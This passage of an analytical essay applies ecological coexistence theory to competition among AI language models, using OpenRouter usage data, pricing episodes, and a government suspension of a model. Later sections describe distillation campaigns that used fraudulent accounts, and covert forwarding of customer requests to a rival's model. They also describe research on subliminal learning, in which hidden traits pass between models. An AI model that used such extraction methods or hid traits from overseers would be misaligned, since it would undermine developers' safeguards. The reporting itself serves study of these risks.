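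It is also unclear whether developers are responding to each other. When Raman and colleagues separated the old model's weakness from the rival's strength, the rival's strength did not predict how good the new model would be. Developers improved most where their own old models were weak. Diminishing returns could explain this, since early improvements are easier. Copying could also explain it, but copied improvements look the same in the data as a developer's own discoveries.

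The overall gap between models has narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. Some of this narrowing could come from leading developers releasing several similar models, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

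At the same time, usage spread across more developers. The effective number of developers on OpenRouter, the service whose traffic Raman and colleagues used to count the effective number of models, rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader received 70 per cent of the traffic, so customers seem to be dividing their use among more developers whose models are close in quality. But some of this traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically, and OpenRouter handles only part of the market.

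These records suggest that trade-offs among today's models exist and can change, but they don't show that competition caused the convergence or that fluctuation kept the models in use. In the example with the generalist, the range of conditions that allowed coexistence shrank and then disappeared as the trade-off narrowed. In the market so far, however, more developers have gained substantial use while performance gaps have shrunk. That could be because price, habit and taste have more effect on which model people choose when differences in quality are small. The species example includes none of these factors.

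### Do more models bring more variety?

A developer's model often reaches users through another company, which chooses what to offer. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market with model providers, platforms and users. Each platform offers one model, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform earns its share of users multiplied by the quality they receive.

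One of their examples has two platforms and two equally common types of user. At first only models 1 and 2 exist:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for type A users | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Quality for type B users | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The platforms choose different models. The platform with model 1 attracts all type A users and earns half of 0.90, or 0.45. If it switched to model 2, the platforms would split the users evenly and earn about 0.41 each. Model 1 stays in use because half of the users slightly prefer it, even though its average quality is much lower.

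Model 3 then becomes available. It is better than model 1 for both types of user, so model 1 no longer attracts anyone. A platform competing against model 3 would keep type B users and earn 0.40 by offering model 2, but it would earn 0.42 by offering model 3 instead. Both platforms therefore end up offering model 3. The number of models in use falls from two to one, and the average quality that users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84. If one platform had offered model 2 and the other model 3, average quality would have risen to about 0.86, but the platform offering model 2 would have earned less than it does by offering model 3.

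The loss of quality is tiny, and Wei and colleagues chose the numbers to show that such a loss is possible, so we can't tell from the example how common it is. The logic is similar to that of the generalist among the two species. Type B users still prefer model 2, but model 3 is good enough for both types that developers profit more from copying another developer's choice of model than from serving a minority well. This is more likely when one type of user makes up most of the market.

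Platforms may also fail to settle on any choice. Wei and colleagues describe a market with three models and three types of user, where each model is best for one type, second-best for another and useless to the third. Whichever two models are on offer, the platform earning less can earn more by switching to the third model. The other platform then has the same reason to switch, so all three models keep returning to use even though nothing outside the market has changed. A record of usage would look much like Hutchinson's unsettled contest, but keeping prices and rules constant would not stop the switching.

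The team also ran the game with five versions of an image generator, fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, and six groups of simulated users with different tastes. With three platforms, adding a model increased diversity only if it differed enough from those already available. Adding a strong model that was a close substitute for the leader reduced diversity. The result fits the theory but is difficult to interpret, because the formula for diversity measures how evenly users are spread among platforms, not among models. So three platforms offering the same model would split the users equally and score as perfectly diverse.

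Wei and colleagues then considered a developer who knows users' tastes and the quality of existing models. They trained a new model partly for the quality it would deliver to users it could win from its rivals. It replaced the best of the existing models and dominated the simulated market, although it produced a narrower range of pictures. Users were better off on average. Unlike a species, the developer could choose to design its entrant around the competitors already present, and it did.

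New entrants can also concentrate a market when users learn from experience. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, gave ten simulated users a choice of six language models for answering factual questions. Each user came to prefer models that had answered correctly, while still occasionally trying others. After 100 rounds a seventh model joined. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is higher when a few models have most of the use. The last two columns convert it into an effective number of models:

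| Late entrant | Index before entry | Index after entry | Effective models before | Effective models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, the best on the questions | 1,941 | 2,430 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, fourth of seven | 3,177 | 3,789 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Effective variety fell in both markets after entry, even though each had one more model. When Qwen3 entered late, it took 36 per cent of the questions, and four of the weaker models fell to between 4 and 7 per cent each. One would expect this when a clearly better model arrives.

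In the other market, DeepSeek's entry probably wasn't the main cause of the rise in concentration. Qwen3 was already there, and its share rose from 52 to 58 per cent after DeepSeek joined. The users were still learning which model was best, so concentration might have increased anyway. Kim and colleagues did not run a comparison market for 200 rounds without a late entry, and ten users are too few for precise figures. Their simulation also rewards only correct answers, so it leaves out the differences in taste that kept two models in use in the game with platforms.

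Competition has the opposite effect when customers value being different. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Manish Raghavan models people who use AI to produce content and earn less if others produce the same thing. He tests the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If most players use a model that usually suggests "salmon", a less accurate model that suggests "snapper" can be better.

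Raghavan proves that stronger competition makes output more varied in this setting, though still less varied than would be best overall. The model that does best alone may not do best among many competitors, so a developer can profit by filling a gap that existing models leave. The key assumption is that two users of the same model get similar answers even if they word their requests differently. In Raghavan's experiments, changing the wording altered the ranking of answers much less than changing the model did, which supports this assumption.

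This argument applies more to advertising, fiction and art than to tax advice. A company that wants its contracts checked needs a correct answer, and it loses nothing if its competitors get the same one. Pressure for variety may therefore be weakest in the uses where shared mistakes would do the most harm.

Evaluation could preserve some variety by rewarding more than one kind of success. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) considers separate leaderboards for groups such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the paper, a developer has a reason to enter a model that cannot come first overall if it could win one of these leaderboards. The reward comes from users having different requirements at the same time, as it did for the specialists under lexicase selection, and does not depend on changing conditions.

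### The cost of having few users

None of the invasion rates so far include a cost for a rare competitor to wait for better conditions. Similarly, the cost of investment in Raman and colleagues' game starts at zero, so a small developer can invest a little and stay in the contest. But real developers also have costs that hardly depend on how many people use their models, including research staff, safety testing and training the next version. These fixed costs put a developer with few users at a disadvantage, because each user has to cover a larger share.

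Suppose a market has 10 million users, and each brings a developer $5 a month after the cost of answering their queries. Keeping a model competitive costs another $5 million a month. The developer needs one million users, or 10 per cent of the market, to break even. At 1 per cent, it brings in $0.5 million a month, for a loss of $4.5 million. The whole market brings in $50 million a month, so it can support at most ten such models, however much deployment conditions fluctuate.

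In the invented lottery market from the discussion of the storage effect, a rare model could grow by about 9 per cent a month on average if a tenth of users chose again each month. It would take 25 months to grow from 1 per cent of users to 10, and with the costs above, its developer would lose about $76 million over that period. The model's positive invasion rate means it would pass the ecologists' test for recovery, but it can recover only if someone is willing to finance those losses.

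A model with a small share of use can lose even more of it if its developer responds by spending less on training. The next version then falls further behind, more users leave, and the developer has even less money for training. Ecologists call a similar pattern an *Allee effect*, in which a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, because it is small. Coexistence depends on rare models having an advantage, and this effect turns rarity into a disadvantage. A model tends to disappear if its share falls below some threshold but may recover if its share is above it, so which models survive can depend on the market's history.

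Fluctuation makes this danger worse. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020) points out that a population whose changes are proportional to its size spends much of its time near zero when the environment varies, because its gains are small when it is small. A rare model could likewise spend long periods below the share it needs to cover its fixed costs.

A model with a small share has other disadvantages. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines competition between models with similar basic abilities, where experience from earlier use can decide which one a business chooses. According to the paper, a business that changes models may have to rewrite its instructions, safeguards and automated procedures, even if the two models score equally well on benchmarks. In the paper's economic model, a business stays with its existing supplier when a rival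 would give the same quality. An entrant therefore has to be enough better to cover the cost of switching, while the established supplier gains further experience from every customer it keeps.

Some models can survive with a small share. Once a developer has paid to train a model, it can keep offering the model as long as the remaining users cover its running costs. A large company can also fund a rarely used model from its other business. If a developer releases a model's parameters, other firms can offer the model without paying to train it. Such a model may last for years with a tiny share, but it will fall behind unless someone pays to improve it.

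Fixed costs also affect competition between specialists and generalists. If being good at everything makes each answer more expensive, a cheaper specialist can keep the customers who need only one thing. The generalist's extra cost per answer resembles the higher death rate that allowed species 1 to return. If generality instead requires an expensive training run but adds little to the cost of each answer, a large developer can spread the expense over all its users. An extra $100 million of training costs $10 per user for a model with 10 million users, but $1,000 per user for a model with 100,000. This fixed cost protects the established generalist from small competitors, including those that would be better in some future conditions.

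## What usage records show when conditions change

A model with few users can stay in use until conditions improve only if some of those users keep using it. In the invented lottery market, the number of users who choose again each month was an assumption. Records of actual use allow rough estimates of that number, and they also cover a few occasions when a price or a rule changed overnight.

### Who stays with a model

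The largest public record comes from OpenRouter, the service whose traffic Raman and colleagues used to show that use has spread across more models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed requests totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025. They knew each request's time, model and length but could not read its text. To measure retention, they grouped a model's users by the month they first tried it and counted how many used it again in each later month. A user who skipped a month and came back counted as retained.

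The investor Tunguz (2025) concluded from the same data that most models lose 60 to 70 per cent of their users within the first month. Only a few groups of users had much better retention. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, though *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) puts the Gemini figure at almost 35 per cent. GPT-4o mini had one loyal group, the users who joined at its launch in July 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had none, and every month's newcomers left at about the same high rate.

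Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users stay with the first model that solves a difficult problem for them, because they then build software and habits around it. That may be right, but the records don't include users' reasons for leaving. People who try a model in its first month could also stay because they are more committed users of AI in general.

Whatever the reason, this pattern suggests that coexistence is less likely. A rare model has to gain lasting users again whenever conditions favour it, but these models gained most of theirs around launch. In the lottery market, by contrast, users who joined in a later good period were as likely to stay as those who joined at the start.

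DeepSeek's models were a partial exception. Among people who first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share still active fell, then rose around the third month. A group of DeepSeek V3 users showed a similar rise around the second month. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these users tried the alternatives and came back, but people with irregular work would produce the same rise. DeepSeek's models were also among the most used open-weight models at the time, so they were not recovering from low use.

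### Comparing retention with the lottery model

In the lottery market, a fraction d of users chose again each period. If users leave at a steady rate, 40 per cent remaining after five months means that about 17 per cent leave each month. At the other extreme, Tunguz (2026) puts the least sticky models in the high single digits after five months. If 8 per cent remain, about 40 per cent leave each month. The table puts these rates into the lottery formula, with the rare model's pull again alternating between four times its rival's and a quarter of it:

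| Retention | Users who choose again each month | Growth rate when rare | Lowest multiplier that allows recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best groups: 40% left after five months | 17% | 0.136 | 0.51 |
| Weak groups: 8% left after five months | 40% | 0.216 | 0.58 |
| A typical model's first month: 65% lost | 65% | 0.207 | 0.70 |

At all of these rates, fluctuation could protect a rare model. Even with 65 per cent of users choosing again each month, the model could survive a permanent 30 per cent disadvantage. But these results rely on invented swings in the models' pull, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the swings were small or the models responded alike to changing conditions, the same retention would give almost no protection.

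Retention is also an imperfect measure of d, with errors in both directions. A company counts as retained even if it compares models every week and keeps choosing Claude, and so does a customer who moves 95 per cent of their work elsewhere. Someone who sends a single test message counts as lost, although they never relied on the model. Because so many people leave in the first month, an established model's remaining users probably leave more slowly than a steady rate implies.

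OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy. Its customers reach hundreds of models through one interface, so they can switch by changing a model's name in a line of code. A hospital that has certified a system would have a much lower d. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models, and its traffic doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude through their own apps.

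Three OpenRouter employees and two employees of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote *State of AI*. OpenRouter earns money from customers who want access to many models. There is little reason to suspect the retention figures, since they are unflattering to most models. The paper's conclusion that variety is "not a transient phase but a fundamental property of the market" deserves more suspicion, because a year of data from one platform cannot establish it.

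### Shares that kept moving

Open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues described the balance between open and closed models as an equilibrium at roughly 30 per cent, but it did not last. Chinese open-weight models alone had grown from 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks, and by September 2026 they had passed 50 per cent, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

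The leading developers changed as well. The table compares a ranking page that OpenRouter (2025) published with OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which covers use up to 15 September 2026:

| Developer | Share of tokens in 2025 | Models in the top ten, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 28.6% | 0 |
| Google | 19.6% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 13.2% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 9.5% | 1 (first place) |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 5.7% | 0 |
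| DeepSeek | 5.4% | 3 |

Tencent had two models on the 2026 list, and Z.ai, Xiaomi and Nvidia had one each. No model with a loyal group in the retention study was still in the top ten.

Cheap models look more important than they are when usage is measured in tokens. Tunguz (2026) calculates that 84 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art, and that the six models with most of the traffic cost about 2.5 per cent as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Many people may therefore pay for Anthropic's models even though the company is absent from the top ten. Token counts also don't measure how much depends on a model, since a role-playing game can use more tokens than a hospital's diagnostic system.

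DeepSeek's history is the closest example in these records of a recovery from rarity. Its models had more than half of all open-weight traffic in late 2024, and the company had 5.4 per cent of all traffic by the 2025 ranking. Its share then doubled in the six months to June 2026, according to an article listed on OpenRouter's blog (2026), and the news site Forkast put that share at 17.6 per cent in the middle of the year. But the growth came from a new model, DeepSeek V4. The company replaced R1 and V3, which did not regain their users when conditions changed.

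Much of the variety on OpenRouter could also be explained without fluctuation, by people using different models for different tasks. In 2025, programming and technology made up over 80 per cent of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. If this split reflects lasting differences in what the models do well, both companies' models could stay in use even if conditions never changed.

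A market can also be varied even if each customer depends on one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mixture of models, but such apps serve many people, so the mixture may only reflect their different preferences. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service and found that more firms were using several models but that most still concentrated their use on one. They interpret the use of several models as experimentation rather than lasting reliance. An outage of a firm's main model would therefore still stop its work, even if its competitors used other models.

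### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a change almost as abrupt as the jumps in the theorems on random switching. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more powerful related model. Goodman reported in the *Law Society Gazette* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The programmer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute that evening. One message got a normal reply, and the next got an error with the words "Please use Opus 4.8" (an older Anthropic model).

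The change then reversed in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a small group of organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

No public data appear to show where Fable 5's users went during those 19 days, or how many came back. OpenRouter could measure this for its own customers, and it has published analyses of a price rise, a change in how one Claude model counts tokens, and a set of discounts. But its list of articles through October 2026 includes nothing on the suspension.

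Indirect evidence suggests that many users may have stayed with Anthropic. The error message directed them to another Claude model, and Fradkin found a similar pattern when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously change. If people also move mainly between versions of Claude when one disappears, a suspension does little to help competing developers.

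Forkast argues instead that US restrictions are pushing companies towards Chinese models. But Asplund dates the rapid growth of Chinese open-weight models to March, three months before the suspension, and Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model while Fable 5 was unavailable. Either the earlier growth or the new release could explain gains that look like a response to the government's order.

Complete records would still have a more basic limitation, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and had no settled users. Its traffic on 11 June came from people trying a new model, most of whom would probably have moved on within a month anyway. Suspending a model that companies had relied on for a year would be a much better test of whether users return.

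The order affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. According to DW, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and the models reached OpenRouter's customers only on 9 July. Restrictions like these can favour foreign developers over American ones. But they raise the response correlation among American developers, so they do little to protect a rarely used American model from a dominant American rival.

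### A price cut and what remained of it

OpenRouter did publish figures for a change in price. From 27 July to 14 August 2026 it sold two of the GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) announced the same cuts for Amazon's cloud customers.) For most of the period, Luna therefore cost a tenth of its original price on OpenRouter, and Terra two fifths.

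OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use with the 19 days before the promotion. Use of Luna rose by a factor of 13.8 and use of Terra by a factor of 5.6. Both models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so some growth was likely without it. But use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two and had no discount until 17 August, rose by only 11 per cent. Price is therefore the most likely cause of most of the increase for Luna and Terra.

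These responses are far larger than *State of AI* suggests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, but they compared different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. For a fluctuating market, the relevant measure is how use responds when the price of one model changes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent cut raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. Luna's increase implies a rise of about 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent cut, and Terra's implies about 1.9 per cent.

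Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' shares and the rest from other OpenAI models. Because total traffic was growing, a falling share did not usually mean falling use. Most other large developers' token counts rose during the promotion, although Anthropic's declined.

When the promotion ended, both models' prices doubled, but average daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the promotion. Only 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models came back in that time, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users than average. Six days is too short to count people who use a model once a month. Prices also hadn't returned to where they started, since OpenAI's own cuts remained and Luna still cost a fifth of its July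 price. A month later, Luna was the most used model on OpenRouter.

This episode shows that a model with a tiny share can grow quickly when conditions favour it. But it is only one good period, and an invasion rate has to include bad periods too. OpenAI also created the good period itself and had other income to pay for it, which a small developer might not have.

Competitors can respond just as deliberately. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was short of computing capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*) attributes the decision to competition from Sol. If developers match each other's offers within weeks, a rare model has little time to gain lasting users from a temporary advantage.

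### Changes that recur and changes that don't

The storage effect and the theorems on random switching both need conditions that keep coming back. The changes in these records are a mixture:

| Change | Did it reverse? | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Yes, after 19 days | It has happened once |
| OpenRouter's discount on Luna and Terra | Yes, after 19 days | Sol had its own discount three days later |
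| OpenAI's list-price cuts of 30 July | Not by 20 August | Further cuts are likely |
| Programming's rise from 11% to over 50% of tokens | Not by November 2025 | It looks like a trend |
| A new model takes the lead | Not for the old model | Yes, with a different model each time |

Government restrictions could recur. Fortune (2026) described the system still in place after Fable 5 returned as "essentially a licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in August the administration completed an unpublished framework for the most advanced models. But the usage records contain only one suspension, which is not enough to estimate a switching rate.

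Outages recur and reverse more reliably, but they may not move many users between models. When a company hosting a model has an outage, OpenRouter by default sends the request to another company hosting the same model. It tries a different model only if the customer has asked for that. Customers who do switch models during an outage can return an hour later, and the rival model then has no lasting gain in users to help it survive when conditions are worse for it.

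The largest changes have gone in one direction. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version of the 2025 paper, that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A model that was good value in early 2025 won't become good value again when conditions fluctuate, because newer models are both better and cheaper. Some old models remain available, especially those with open weights, but that alone doesn't bring users back.

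The lead among developers does keep changing. Tunguz calculates that the average frontier model stays in the lead for 41 days. At the steady rates used above, a model would lose about 22 per cent of its best group of users in that time and about half of a weak group. Users therefore replace models at broadly the same speed as the lead changes, and Hutchinson expected competition to remain unsettled in that case. But unsettled competition is not the same as coexistence, because a developer that falls behind recovers only if it can pay for a better model.

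These records can't show what would have happened under steady conditions, because there is no comparison market where prices, rules and models stayed the same. The study of Kansas grasses used decades of yearly maps to simulate a constant climate, but AI models change too quickly for a similar study. Fable 5.1 was on OpenRouter's list by mid-September, 14 weeks after the release of Fable 5. If each leader lasts 41 days, that is enough time for only two or three changes of leader. Nobody has measured an invasion rate for an AI model, and few models stay in serious use long enough for anyone to measure one.

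Researchers could follow developers instead, since some have been gaining and losing users for years. Their measurements would then combine any effect of fluctuating conditions with each developer's ability to keep releasing competitive models. Discounts that start on known dates would help separate the two, because a developer's price can change while its model stays the same. With enough such discounts, researchers could use OpenRouter's daily records to run the test for buffering that Johnson and colleagues recommend to ecologists.

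## What developers share

A developer that falls behind needs a better model to recover, but it doesn't have to invent everything in that model itself. Much of what makes one model good can pass to another, by routes that work at very different speeds:

| Route | What it carries over | How soon it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Common web data | Facts, errors and habits of writing | At the next large training run |
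| Open weights | The whole model | Within hours of release |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Skills and ways of answering | Collection can start the same day, but training takes longer |
| Published methods | Ways of training | Once another team can reproduce them |
| Common tests | A standard for good answers | Over several releases |

### Common data, methods and tests

Developers who gather training text from the public web collect many of the same pages. If a popular health site gives the wrong dose for a drug and hundreds of other sites repeat it, models from unrelated companies may all learn the error. Outsiders can't easily measure this overlap. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) notes that the training data of fully closed models are not public. The web also contains text that models wrote, so a developer can train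 on a rival's answers without meaning to.

Developers share methods through papers and free software. *LoRA*, a technique published in 2022, adapts a model by training a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Anyone can use it through a software library from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of AI models. About 30 per cent of the derived models that Laufer and colleagues studied there have documentation containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", probably because their makers used standard training packages. A shared method is weaker evidence that two models are alike than a shared ancestor is, because two teams can apply the same method to different data and get different models.

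Shared leaderboards give developers a reason to improve the same skills, and a shared judge may affect their models more directly. Training often requires a huge number of decisions about which answers are good, and a strong model can make them more cheaply than people can. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Xiaomi did too. If Claude scored a certain kind of wrong answer too highly, training could push all three companies' models towards that mistake, even if none of them copied any of Claude's sentences.

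### Families of open models

When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can copy the model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Laufer and colleagues mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Of the original model's 18 direct descendants, 13 are compressed versions of it and five are fine-tuned, so counting models overstates the family's variety. A few other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

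Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, which are short records of each model's task, languages, licence and so on. As expected, members of a family resembled each other more than randomly chosen models did. Surprisingly, "siblings", which are models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, with each model more like its parent than its siblings. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two children share only about 81. If siblings are more alike than that, the people who fine-tune models must tend to make the same changes, perhaps because they serve the same demand.

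Record-keeping may explain part of the result. A fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag that names its parent. Siblings share this tag, but their parent lacks it. Laufer and colleagues found similar trends in the models' longer documentation, but standard software writes much of that too. The changes in task are harder to explain this way. Parent and child had different tasks in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single order, roughly from basic processing of text and speech, through translation and text generation, to classification.

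None of these comparisons used the models' weights or answers, so they can't establish whether siblings make the same mistakes. They do show how widely one model can spread. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that websites may use it for moderation. Sites that use it would tend to block the same innocent pictures.

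### Training on a rival's answers

Developers often use distillation, a standard technique, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They can also distill a rival's model without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training on the replies.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and it gave totals for five of them:

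| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, which hides how intense some campaigns were. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

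MiniMax provides the best evidence of how quickly one developer can start copying another's model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train, test and release its own model, so the new skills would have taken longer than a day to reach its users.

A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It names six companies, including StepFun, which is not in Anthropic's account, and says they distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A model with several teachers need not closely resemble any one of them, but if several developers use the same set of teachers, their models may resemble each other.

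The evidence is stronger on how much copying took place than on what it achieved. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of the account records behind its figures. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before GPT-5, so the list can be right only if it covers later updates. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another operation, first seen in early July. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence.

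Even an accurate count of exchanges doesn't measure how alike two models become. Anthropic says its research found that distillation improves reasoning in areas the copied answers barely cover, while the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If so, a distilled model could resemble the original in coding and still respond very differently to a request for help with a cyberattack.

Some of the sameness may come from developers forwarding requests to another company's model, rather than from training. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected requests. If so, usage records would count requests that Claude answered as use of Kimi or DeepSeek, and would overstate the variety of models in use. A company that kept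 Kimi as a backup for Claude would have had no backup for any request that Moonshot forwarded.

This route may be getting harder to use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's private reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). But developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers that trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

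### Hidden traits and shared ancestors

Distillation can also copy traits unintentionally. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from text that never mentions it. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This happened when teacher and student started from the same base model. Hidden traits could therefore spread among models derived from the same open model, but the finding is not evidence that they would pass from Claude to a model that Alibaba built separately.

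Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. They mainly used two small open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and asked every student 50 questions 100 times each. In one experiment, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but it was only 12.9 per cent when they tested the same student without the standard opening instruction from its training examples. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of a LoRA add-on.

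These results make subliminal learning an unlikely main cause of resemblance between competing models, though they don't rule it out in every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. Neither team tested for a shared tendency to misread a contract, which is very different from a fondness for wolves.

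### Copying before conditions change

The theorems on random switching and the lottery model treat traits as fixed. That is reasonable for most species, because a useful mutation has to occur and then spread over many generations, which is too slow to help in the middle of a bad season. (Bacteria are a partial exception, because they can take up genes from other species.)

Copying can end a model's advantage early. If only model A writes good code, it gains users from model B in months when customers need more code. Once B has been trained on A's answers and writes code equally well, those months help both models equally. Copying has then raised their response correlation, which weakens the storage effect. But the models can still respond differently to other conditions. For example, the order that removed Fable 5 in June would not have removed a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers.

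The invented lottery market can show how much speed matters. As before, a tenth of users choose again each month, and the rare model's pull is four times its rival's in half of the months and a quarter of it in the others. Now suppose that a developer at a disadvantage can copy whatever is helping its rival, after which the two models have equal pull until the month ends. If users make their choices at a steady rate through the month, the rare model's growth rates are:

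| Time needed to copy | Both developers copy | Only the established developer copies | Only the rare model's developer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month or more | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Half a month | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.112 |
| A quarter of a month | 0.027 | −0.003 | 0.122 |
| No time | 0 | −0.039 | 0.131 |

When both developers copy, the protection shrinks and eventually disappears. If only the established developer copies, the rare model starts to decline once copying takes less than about eight days, because its good periods become too short to make up for its bad ones.

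The last column shows the opposite effect. A rare model whose developer can copy keeps the gains from its good months and avoids most of the harm from its bad ones, so copying helps keep two models in use. It does this by making the models more alike, which helps users little if both then fail on the same cases.

It's unclear which column best describes the distillation campaigns. The developers who copied Claude were trying to catch up in ability, but Chinese open-weight models were already far from rare on OpenRouter. Copying also has these effects only if it happens faster than conditions change. It took MiniMax a day to redirect its questions, but producing a finished model takes much longer, and an outage or a brief discount would be over by then. Copying is more likely to remove differences in skill, which last long enough for a rival to train a new model.

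### Open weights as a reserve

Open weights can also add variety, because a group that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt an existing one. Laufer and colleagues found that the documentation for large original models tends to list many languages, while the documentation for their descendants usually lists one or a few. This looks like specialisation, although a model may still work in languages that its documentation no longer mentions. Many of these descendants also seem to serve the same users, since the strongest drift was towards English.

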